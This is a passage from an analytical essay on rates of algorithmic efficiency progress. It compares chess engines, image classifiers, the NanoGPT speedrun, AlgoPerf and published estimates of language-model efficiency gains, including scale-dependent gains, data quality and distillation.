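The halving time for image classifiers, 16 months, falls within this recent range for chess. But some of the progress in chess now comes from machine learning, so the similarity is weak evidence that machine learning resembles other software. Stockfish's developers change their network's design, training method and data, as researchers do for other neural networks. In 2021, a new program for graphics processors let them train a high-quality network in a couple of hours. For version 19, they trained on hundreds of billions of positions evaluated by a network made for Leela Chess Zero, a separate engine that runs on graphics processors.

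This training also takes computation that doesn't appear in the record, because a time-limited match measures only the computation used to run the engine (inference). Christiano wanted to leave out knowledge that came from more computation than the old engine's makers could have afforded, because including it "could significantly overstate the returns of human R&D". The neural network is this kind of knowledge, and Christiano planned to use a version of Stockfish from before the network was added.

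One commenter on Christiano's question argued that progress in such games now comes mostly from training neural networks. The commenter cited the Go engine KataGo, which runs on a single processor core with just one trial continuation per move and still reaches a level that older engines can't reach even on large clusters. The commenter thought that the ideas behind the search were old, and that engines improved mainly because new hardware had made the networks practical. If so, even Grace's careful record of Go programs could not have been a good guide to later progress.

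Christiano replied that the objection would hold if machine learning research were unrelated to research on other software, but wasn't convinced that it was unrelated and had seen no evidence for this. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several different fields, Christiano would expect something similar for neural networks. Another commenter objected that chess was a poor choice because chess engines had improved unusually slowly and steadily, through many small tricks particular to chess. Christiano answered that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks".

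Stockfish's history partly supports Christiano on this point. Its developers kept the same search and testing system when they replaced the evaluation, and they still improve the engine through many small changes. The research in the two fields therefore looks similar, but this doesn't show that they progress at the same speed.

Comparing rates of progress requires engines without neural networks. Stockfish 13, 14 and 17 all use one, so the only suitable comparison in the table of engines is between Fritz and Stockfish 8. It gives a halving time of 45 months, which is nearly three times that of image classifiers and close to the 43 months that Koch and colleagues' results imply for mixed integer solvers. This comparison is also at the lowest level of play in the table. Improvements that need fast computers count least at that level, so engines without neural networks may well have improved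 faster on the machines their developers used.

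## Image classifiers and timed training contests

The neural network records most similar to Koch and colleagues' solver tests come from small networks, because each measurement requires a training run. The main studies appeared between 2020 and 2022. Since then, a public contest to train a small language model has produced a far more detailed record, which runs to late 2026.

### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

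The 16-month halving time for image classifiers comes from 15 networks that followed AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown trained public versions of most of them on the ImageNet photographs until each one matched AlexNet, then multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed. EfficientNet's designers supplied the training figures for that network, which was the most efficient. Only five of the 15 set a new record for efficiency, and two needed more computation than AlexNet. One of those two, VGG-11, reached a higher final accuracy, which is what designers usually aim for.

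| Network | Year | Computation needed (AlexNet = 100) | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 100 | – |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 23 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (first version) | 2017 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet (first version) | 2017 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet (second version) | 2018 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The steps are uneven. None of the other networks beat GoogLeNet for about three years, and then two did so in the same year.

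A single idea could save more computation than any of these steps. Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals between a network's layers within a steady range, cut the computation needed to match another network's accuracy by a factor of 14. Such savings do not simply multiply, because they overlap and some depend on each other. Hernandez and Brown, for example, could not get a ShuffleNet to learn at all without batch normalisation. If the savings did multiply, three or four ideas of this size would have produced far more than a 44-fold gain.

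The total saving also depends on details of the training, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of images can change the network. In the usual schedule, the learning rate drops tenfold after 30 passes through the images, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four. AlexNet's last 28 passes raised its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Without those passes, the total saving would have been 30-fold, and the halving time 17 months.

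However, the true saving was probably larger than 44-fold, because AlexNet's developers had tuned it for the accuracy it reached, while nobody had tuned the later networks to reach that accuracy quickly.

### Translation, Go and Dota

Hernandez and Brown also made rougher estimates for other tasks, each from a single pair of systems.

| Task | Systems compared | Saving | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
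| English to French translation | Seq2Seq and Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| English to French translation | GNMT and Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five and its rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

For the first row, they estimated that Seq2Seq took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Training the Transformer in full took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and it matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through, which gives the factor of 61.

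These rates are much higher than the one for images, but they are a weak basis for a forecast. The Go and Dota figures each come from one research group improving its own system over a year or less. Dota's publisher also kept changing the game's rules during the original ten months of training, which wasted some of the computation. The translation figures cover a period that ends with a breakthrough, the Transformer, which is one of the most successful designs in the field.

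*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Florian Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to find how many steps of play each method needed to reach a given score. On Atari video games, that number halved every 10 to 18 months. On simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions, and every 4 to 9 months when it had to work from images. These figures measure data efficiency and could overstate the fall in computation, because a method can reduce the practice it needs by doing more computation on each step.

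### Nine months or sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the rate for image classifiers from published results instead of retraining anything. They built on a collection of 124 vision models and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy on ImageNet from training compute, the number of training images and the year. The part that concerns compute is

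log(effective compute) = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(training compute)

Here *b* is the yearly contribution of better methods and *c* is the contribution of more computation. Better methods match the effect of doubling the computation once they have added c × ln 2, which takes

halving time = ln 2 × c ÷ b

The fitted values, b = 0.159 and c = 0.154, give about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then repeated the fit on random resamples of the data and got an average of nine months, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25 months. Since that interval contains 16 months, the two studies don't contradict each other.

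One of the two reasons Erdil and Besiroglu give for their faster estimate is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. They calculated halving times of 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy (counting only the network's first guess), 5.4 months for 84 percent and 0.7 months for 88 percent. But AlexNet scored around 63 percent on this measure, and their estimate near that level is still only about half the 16-month figure, so the choice of target can't explain the gap. The 0.7-month figure is also an extrapolation, because 88 percent is slightly above the best accuracy they cite for models without additional data.

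Their other reason is that retraining an old network with modern software libraries makes it look better than it originally was. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than running time, and a faster library doesn't change the number of operations. The objection has some merit only for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer from training time, since a faster library would then look like a saving in operations.

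The choice of networks may matter more than either reason. Erdil and Besiroglu used the final accuracy in each publication, which the designers had worked to achieve, whereas Hernandez and Brown stopped training the later networks early. Erdil and Besiroglu also left out networks, such as EfficientNet, that came from automated design searches. They assumed a constant rate of progress and warned that their data were too sparse to show whether the rate had changed.

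### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contests measure the same kind of progress as it happens. In DAWNBench, an early one, entrants trained an image classifier to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network. Within a year the cost of doing this fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold drop, according to Hernandez and Brown. The number of operations needed had fallen only about tenfold in four years, so most of the drop in cost must have come from cheaper machines and better use of them.

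The NanoGPT speedrun excludes hardware gains by holding the machine constant. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenges entrants to train a language model to a given quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. Entrants must use a fixed stream of web text from the FineWeb collection, but they may change almost anything else, including the network's design.

The target is a loss of 3.28 on text not in the training data. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27. Because training results vary by chance, entrants must submit enough runs to show that their average meets the target at the 1 percent significance level.

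The first record time, 45 minutes, is for training AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's version of the smallest GPT-2 model, which he published in May 2024. The halving times below are calculated from the record times.

| Date | Record | Halving time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | 2 months |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 13 months |
| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 6 to 7 months |
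| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | (a single record) |

Over the whole contest, the record time fell about 400-fold, halving every three and a half months on average, but no period in the table matches that rate. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months, largely through improvements that nobody had published outside the contest.

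### Where the savings came from

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by where the idea behind each one came from. Training became 31 times faster over those records. Techniques taken directly from a paper or software library contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6.

Almost all of the first 20 records used imported or adapted ideas, which explains the two-month halving time. Karpathy's version lacked many techniques that researchers already knew, so entrants could improve it as fast as they could add those techniques. A third of the later records contained new inventions, and by then progress was much slower.

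Most of the changes were also simple. In METR's classification, shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas added a further factor of about 1.5, for a total speedup of 31 times. One shallow change, adopting FlexAttention, cut training time by 30 percent. FlexAttention was a new library routine that let the model compare each token with a limited set of others. The labels are one researcher's judgement, made with help from an AI model.

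The best-known of the deeper ideas is Muon, an *optimizer*, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its internal numbers. Standard optimizers scale the change to each number separately, while Muon evens out the strength of changes across a whole grid of numbers in different directions, so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. Jordan reports that it needed about a third fewer examples and added less than 2 percent to the running time. Developers have since used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2.

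Entrants won mostly by saving operations, not by using the chips better as FlashAttention does. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 analysis that accompanies the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that better chip use contributed a factor of only about 1.1 up to early 2026. Jordan's figures also suggest a small contribution. By early 2025 the record run was 15 times faster than Karpathy's and processed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, nearly 14 times fewer. Karpathy's code had already used the chips fairly well, so there was less to gain from using them better.

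### Progress since the original GPT-2

OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019, so the contest can also be treated as the latest part of a record that began that year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the contest's gains over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and finds that efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year. A separate analysis by Parker Whitfill, which METR cites, gives a similar rate. At 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, the computation needed halved every 16 to 18 months, about the same as for AlexNet.

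Karpathy's own figures, quoted by Willison (2026), allow a rough check. Training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 11, as the dark energy analysis estimates for 2019 to 2024, the remaining 55-fold fall implies a halving time of 14 to 15 months.

The speedrun fixes the training text, so its results exclude gains from better text, which Ho thinks may be a large part of progress in language models. Adding an estimate for better data and less wasteful repetition of it raises the gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold and shortens the halving time to ten or eleven months. That estimate is shaky because OpenAI never published how many times it trained GPT-2 on the same text, and the answer could change the result severalfold.

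### From 40 seconds to 7

The record of 28 October 2026 shows how a contest with a fixed target can reward an unexpected kind of saving. Brunborg (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026) noticed that the machine's ordinary processors were mostly idle while the graphics processors trained the model, and used the idle ones to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens followed each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

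The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear between one and five times in the table's source text. On passages like these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the model with hints. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text that people write often, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

The lookup table's saving is real for the task as set, because the table contains no test text. But some of the saving comes from consulting far more text than the model trains on, and memorized phrases may help little with other tasks. Including the lookup-table record shortens the contest's estimated halving time from about five months to three and a half.

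### Contests with stricter rules

AlgoPerf, a contest run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has stricter rules that exclude savings of this sort. It fixes the hardware, the data and the networks, and entrants may change only the training algorithm. The same algorithm has to work on several tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition and translation. The organisers measure how long it takes to reach a set target on each task.

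The first results are from 2024. Distributed Shampoo, a relative of Muon, won among algorithms that allowed some tuning for each task. It trained about 28 percent faster than the baseline, a well-tuned version of the widely used optimizer Adam. Among algorithms that ran without tuning, the winning margin was about 8 percent. Both margins are less than half of one halving, although Adam had been in use for about a decade.

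The speedrun has a similar branch, the optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds and forbids changes to the network's design. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents worked on it for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs, used about 14,000 hours of graphics processor time, and cut the human record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

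People have since gone further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 AI models that started from the same point. Its percentages imply that this starting point was about 3,290 steps and the human record about 2,600. The best model, Fable 5, reached 2,726. Together, people and machines had cut the number of steps by about a fifth.

The main speedrun's 31-fold gain took almost two years, and the optimizer track's results cover a much shorter period, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that changes to the network's design seem to have contributed most to the main speedrun's gain. Contests that hold the design constant, such as AlgoPerf and the optimizer track, therefore leave out a large part of the progress.

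### Comparison with solvers

Most records in the speedrun cut the time only slightly. Brunborg lists 74 records from January 2025 to the autumn of 2026, followed by two more. Half of the 74 cut the time by 1 percent or less, and only three cut it by more than 5 percent. The next record, which combined half a dozen changes, cut it by 41 percent, and the last, which used the lookup table, cut it by 83 percent.

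Solvers have also improved through small gains with occasional jumps. The table shows the largest jump in each of three records. The last column gives that jump's share of the total saving, calculated as the logarithm of the jump divided by the logarithm of the total saving.

| Record | Total saving | Largest single step | Share of all halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby's mixed integer solvers, 1991 to 2007 | 29,000 | 10 | 22% |
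| NanoGPT speedrun, 2024 to 2026 | 400 | 6.0 | 30% |
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 44 | 4.3 | 39% |

Neural networks don't stand out much here, especially since the largest step tends to carry more weight in a short record with few steps. The fastest periods also have a similar cause. The tenfold jump in CPLEX in 1998 came from a backlog of published ideas, and the speedrun's first eight months used up a stock of known techniques. A forecaster who extrapolated from either period would have greatly overestimated later gains.

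The longer neural network records show efficiency improving almost as fast as in the fastest solver series. The computation needed halved about every 16 months for image classifiers and every 16 to 18 months for GPT-2, compared with 13 months in Bixby's series, 43 months in Koch and colleagues' test and about four and a half years for SAT solvers. The solver figures differ by a factor of four, so a forecaster who had them in 2012 could have expected anything from a threefold to a ninetyfold gain by 2019. The actual gain was 44-fold, which is within that range, but the range is too wide to have been much use as a forecast.

 

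Speedrun entrants tune to FineWeb much as solver developers tune to MIPLIB, which inflates both kinds of record. One speedrun record came from fitting a limit in the code to the typical number of documents in FineWeb, and another from ruling out impossible tokens during the final test.

Two rough comparisons suggest that efficiency gains are smaller outside the speedrun. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models, but applied the October 2024 version to a model twelve times as large. That model reached the quality of the largest GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving, while the small model's training time had fallen by a factor of 3.4 to 3.8. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares the speedrun with direct experiments on the methods of 2019 to 2023. The speedrun's rate of improvement implies a 6.8-fold gain over those years, while the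 experiments show a 2.9-fold gain, though they may have missed some improvements.

SAT competitions limit this kind of tuning by including new problems, but the speedrun has used the same test text, about ten million tokens, since it began.

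## Language models

Commercial language models cost too much to retrain just to measure progress, and their developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to try. Researchers therefore estimate efficiency progress for these models from published results. Some fit a curve to the results of many models. Others compare the training compute of equally capable models from different dates.

### Fitting a curve to published results

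Ho and colleagues fitted a curve in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its size and the amount of text it trains on:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can always predict the next word. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from data.

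To model progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text, and that both effects grow at a constant yearly rate. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two rates add up to the growth in effective compute. If better methods have the same effect as doubling both the parameters and the text every 16 months, the computation needed for a given loss halves every eight months.

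"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" collected usable results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and tested about 90 versions of a formula for model performance by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 14 months. This is roughly a threefold gain a year. Epoch AI reports that updated data later widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, or halving times from two months to more than 20 months.

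### Comparing models of equal ability

Loss on a fixed text is a narrow measure of what a chatbot can do, but ordinary tests become too easy within a few years, so old and new models rarely have scores on the same one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests into a single scale of ability. Its main statistical method gave a sixfold efficiency gain a year. A second method, which compared earlier models with later ones that matched them using less computation, gave a central estimate of tenfold, with individual comparisons ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

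*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) relied on direct comparisons of this kind. Scher prefers the median result of 16-fold per year to the 60-fold in the title because extreme values affect the median less, and such values are easy to get with so few models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, it would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. The two companies probably differed in efficiency before either model came out, so most of this gap isn't progress.

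The table adds a third statistical estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and Anson Ho's best guess from 2026. The halving times are calculated from the central figures.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Fitted curve | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted curve | 6 | 2 to 50 | 5 months |
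| Scher, 2025 | Models of equal ability | 16 | 2 to 200 | 3 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted curve | 3 | 2 to 40 | 8 months |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 | 4 months |

The ranges differ in kind. The range in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues covers different families of models. Scher's range is an 80 percent interval around an overall guess of 20-fold, and Ho's is also an 80 percent interval.

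Ho's guess is higher than most of the estimates partly because it covers *post-training*, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Companies publish too little about how much computation post-training takes for anyone to estimate a trend. To check the general size of the gains, Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

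All the central estimates show progress at least twice as fast as for image classifiers, which had a halving time of 16 months. But the low end of most of the ranges is a twofold gain a year, or a halving time of 12 months, and the low end of the 2024 study's range is slower than the rate for image classifiers.

### Laboratories of different quality

Anyone who fits such a curve assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that methods differ between laboratories, and that a laboratory chooses how much computation and text to use based partly on how good its methods are.

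If laboratories with better methods use less training text because they can beat their rivals without more, models trained on little text will do surprisingly well compared with others of the same date. The fitted curve will then understate the benefit of adding text. The analyst calculates progress by dividing the yearly improvement by this benefit, so the estimate will be too high. If the best laboratories instead use the most text, the estimate will be too low.

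Whitfill isn't certain which case applies but found a clue in β, the benefit from more text. It is around 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in the curve fitted by Ho and colleagues. Taken at face value, this means Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. In a simulation with true progress of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 or 93 percent when quality and amount of text were moderately correlated, depending on the direction of the correlation.

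Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating. If growth were really nine times slower, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13 percent, and the halving time would be nearly six years. Language models would then have improved about as slowly as linear programming solvers did in Koch and colleagues' test.

A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gave an example of how much laboratories can differ in efficiency. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two newer model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold gap equals about two years of progress.

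Direct comparisons have the same problem, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 show. Ho still thinks efficiency probably improves severalfold each year, because different estimation methods all give that result. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since the methods use much the same models and mostly share the same weaknesses. Whitfill recommends experiments in which the researcher controls how much computation each technique gets.

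### Undoing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran *ablations* on small models, replacing one modern part of a model with an older version and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200 for the right token. They adjusted the learning rate for each version so that an older part wouldn't perform worse merely because the learning rate suited the newer one.

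| Part of the model | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (shapes the output of each unit) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (marks the order of the tokens) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation (keeps signals at a steady strength) | After attention | Before attention | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |
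| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW | 1.67 |

The gains are small, and they shrink further in combination. If the separate gains multiplied, undoing all the changes except the optimizer should have reduced efficiency by a factor of about 3.5, but the actual factor was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Old components work better with each other than with new ones, so reverting one change at a time exaggerates the gain from each.

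They took estimates for other changes from earlier research. They estimated that a *mixture of experts*, in which only some parts of the network process each token, saves up to about half the computation. Poor methods of splitting text into tokens can increase the computation needed by 68 percent. They also noticed that papers proposing a new technique report larger gains than later papers comparing several techniques, much as Grace had warned about retrospectives on algorithms.

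Together, the tested changes account for less than a tenfold efficiency gain, and the changes taken from the literature account for less than a further tenfold gain. The fitted curve from 2024 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

The commenter who raised Gopher objected that the field has produced more than 40 innovations, and listed many in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the experiments left out. One of the researchers replied that these came after the study's mid-2023 cutoff. The reply is fair, but it means the small gains in the table are a poor guide to progress since then.

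### An advantage that grows with scale

Most of the missing gain, according to Gundlach and colleagues, comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can look directly at every earlier token. They trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer, and fitted the results to

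loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. A larger α means that the loss falls faster as computation grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. From these values, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly in proportion to C^0.39, so ten times as much computation makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

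The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (A revised version of the study gives 7.9 and 29.) If the trend lines continue to about 10²³ FLOP, modern methods would need over 20,000 times less computation than the LSTM. No other change tested in the study had an advantage that grew like this with computation. A Transformer with 2017-style parts had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, and changing the optimizer made little difference to the slope.

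Their other scale-dependent improvement corrected a planning error. For a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any additional computation to make models larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and text should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the error partly to the earlier experiments, which used small models and didn't count some of their parameters.

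The study's formulas show how much computation the error wasted. With 10²³ operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Following the Chinchilla formula, developers could match the larger model's loss with about a seventh of the computation. At 10²⁰ operations the two rules perform almost equally well, which helps explain why nobody noticed the error sooner. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated the saving at only two- to fourfold for the largest models of its time.

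Gundlach and colleagues calculated a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM by 2025. The Transformer contributed a factor of 846 and the rebalancing a factor of nearly 10, which together account for 91 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

### Progress without new discoveries

An improvement of this kind can make efficiency appear to rise for years without any new discoveries. Byrnes imagines a world in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the size of their training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, an analyst could record a tenfold gain in efficiency.

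Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that if training compute had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, with a halving time of 13 months instead of seven. Even at that scale, nearly all of the gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out scale-dependent changes and gets a gain of about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or a halving time of eight years. The same experiments therefore support all three halving times, depending on which gains the analyst counts.

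Like the Transformer, classical algorithms save more on larger problems, and newer chess engines gain more from longer games. Language models differ in how much their training runs have grown. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the computation behind leading models rose 4.2-fold a year. With this growth, developers kept moving to scales where the Transformer's advantage was larger.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Better methods then help only if there is enough compute to use them. The paper calls it conclusive that past progress favoured large scales, but the experiments can't support that much confidence.

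The largest LSTM runs by Gundlach and colleagues used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their estimate for 10²³ FLOP extends the line at least a millionfold. Their revised total for 2023 is 3,360-fold (the first version had 6,930-fold). They tested how this total changes if the difference in slope is 25 percent larger or smaller. Even if the lines must match the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that condition, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, though this test is unreasonably harsh because it allows lines that miss the measurements.

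The lines fit the data very well within the measured range. The larger doubts are whether they stay straight beyond it and whether the comparison was fair to the LSTM. Developers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but there is little research on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Nobody has trained an LSTM at close to the scale of a modern chatbot, so the 20,000-fold gain is relative to training runs that no company would have attempted.

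The published results can't settle the matter either. Ho and colleagues tried formulas with varying slopes, which predicted the held-back results almost as well as the version they chose. Later models in their data also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale. There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale for small models, but the size of that advantage at 10²³ FLOP is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

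The study may also understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. It treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

### Better data

Beren Millidge offers a rival explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs much better. Millidge attributes this mainly to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and far closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2's data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce training data, each have revenues of around $1 billion.

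Data of this sort raises test scores much more than it lowers the loss on a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles. It therefore explains the estimates based on test scores, such as Scher's, better than it explains the threefold rate from 2024, which is based on loss. Ho notes that models improved over the year before the 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which fits this explanation but not scale dependence.

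Millidge admitted to having little hard evidence and proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment, did essentially this. It combined seven model designs from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with seven public text collections from the same years. It used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

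Over the six years, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold reduction, but the newest design with the newest data reduced computation only about 15-fold compared with the oldest design and data. As in the ablations, the separate gains combined to less than expected. The overall gain was 1.57-fold a year, which halves the computation needed about every 18 months and is well below the threefold yearly gain in the 2024 estimate.

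The split between data and design could change at larger scales. Carefully chosen text helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model can learn from almost everything, and strict selection leaves it too little text to train on. Many design changes also matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same web scrape, so the experiment didn't cover synthetic data or the expert-written material that companies buy.

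The choice of test matters too, because better data is partly data that resembles the test. Models trained on the Pile, for example, did worse than models trained on the older web pages it was meant to replace, probably because the Pile contains a lot of code, patents and legal opinions, while the benchmarks consist of questions in everyday English. Solver developers gain in a similar way by tuning on public benchmark problems, but a solver must still find a correct answer to each new problem.

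### Distillation

A developer can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called *distillation*. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT and took 3 percent as much computation to train.

Whether distillation counts as efficiency progress depends on which computation is included. The 3 percent figure excludes the computation used to train BERT, which the small model learned to imitate. Analysts normally count only the small model's training, so a distilled model looks like a large gain in efficiency. Chess rating lists also leave out the computation used to produce Stockfish's training data. Distillation alone can't produce a model better than the best existing one with the same amount of computation. Ho doubts that distillation explains all the efficiency gains, since some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still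 found rapid progress.

### An itemised account

Byrnes, who writes as an outsider to the field, tried to list all the sources of progress and put a number on each. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Better use of the chips can bring large gains at first, but the total gain is limited. Methods for handling long texts are important, but their effect is hard to quantify, and some advances, such as training models to reason, don't fit well into a measure of efficiency.

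One commenter rejected this last category, arguing that when a small model learns to reason and can then match a much larger one that hasn't, that is an ordinary gain in efficiency. Ho's figures support this view. Early reasoning models matched test scores that conventional models would have needed roughly ten times the training compute to reach. But reasoning models also use far more compute for each answer, so some of the computation moves from training to inference.

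Byrnes checked the list against the 600-fold fall in the cost of training a model as good as the largest GPT-2, and suggested that sixfold came from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and eightfold from better data. These are guesses that happen to multiply to the right total. If they are about right, better algorithms and data together cut the number of training operations 40-fold in seven years, halving it every 16 months.

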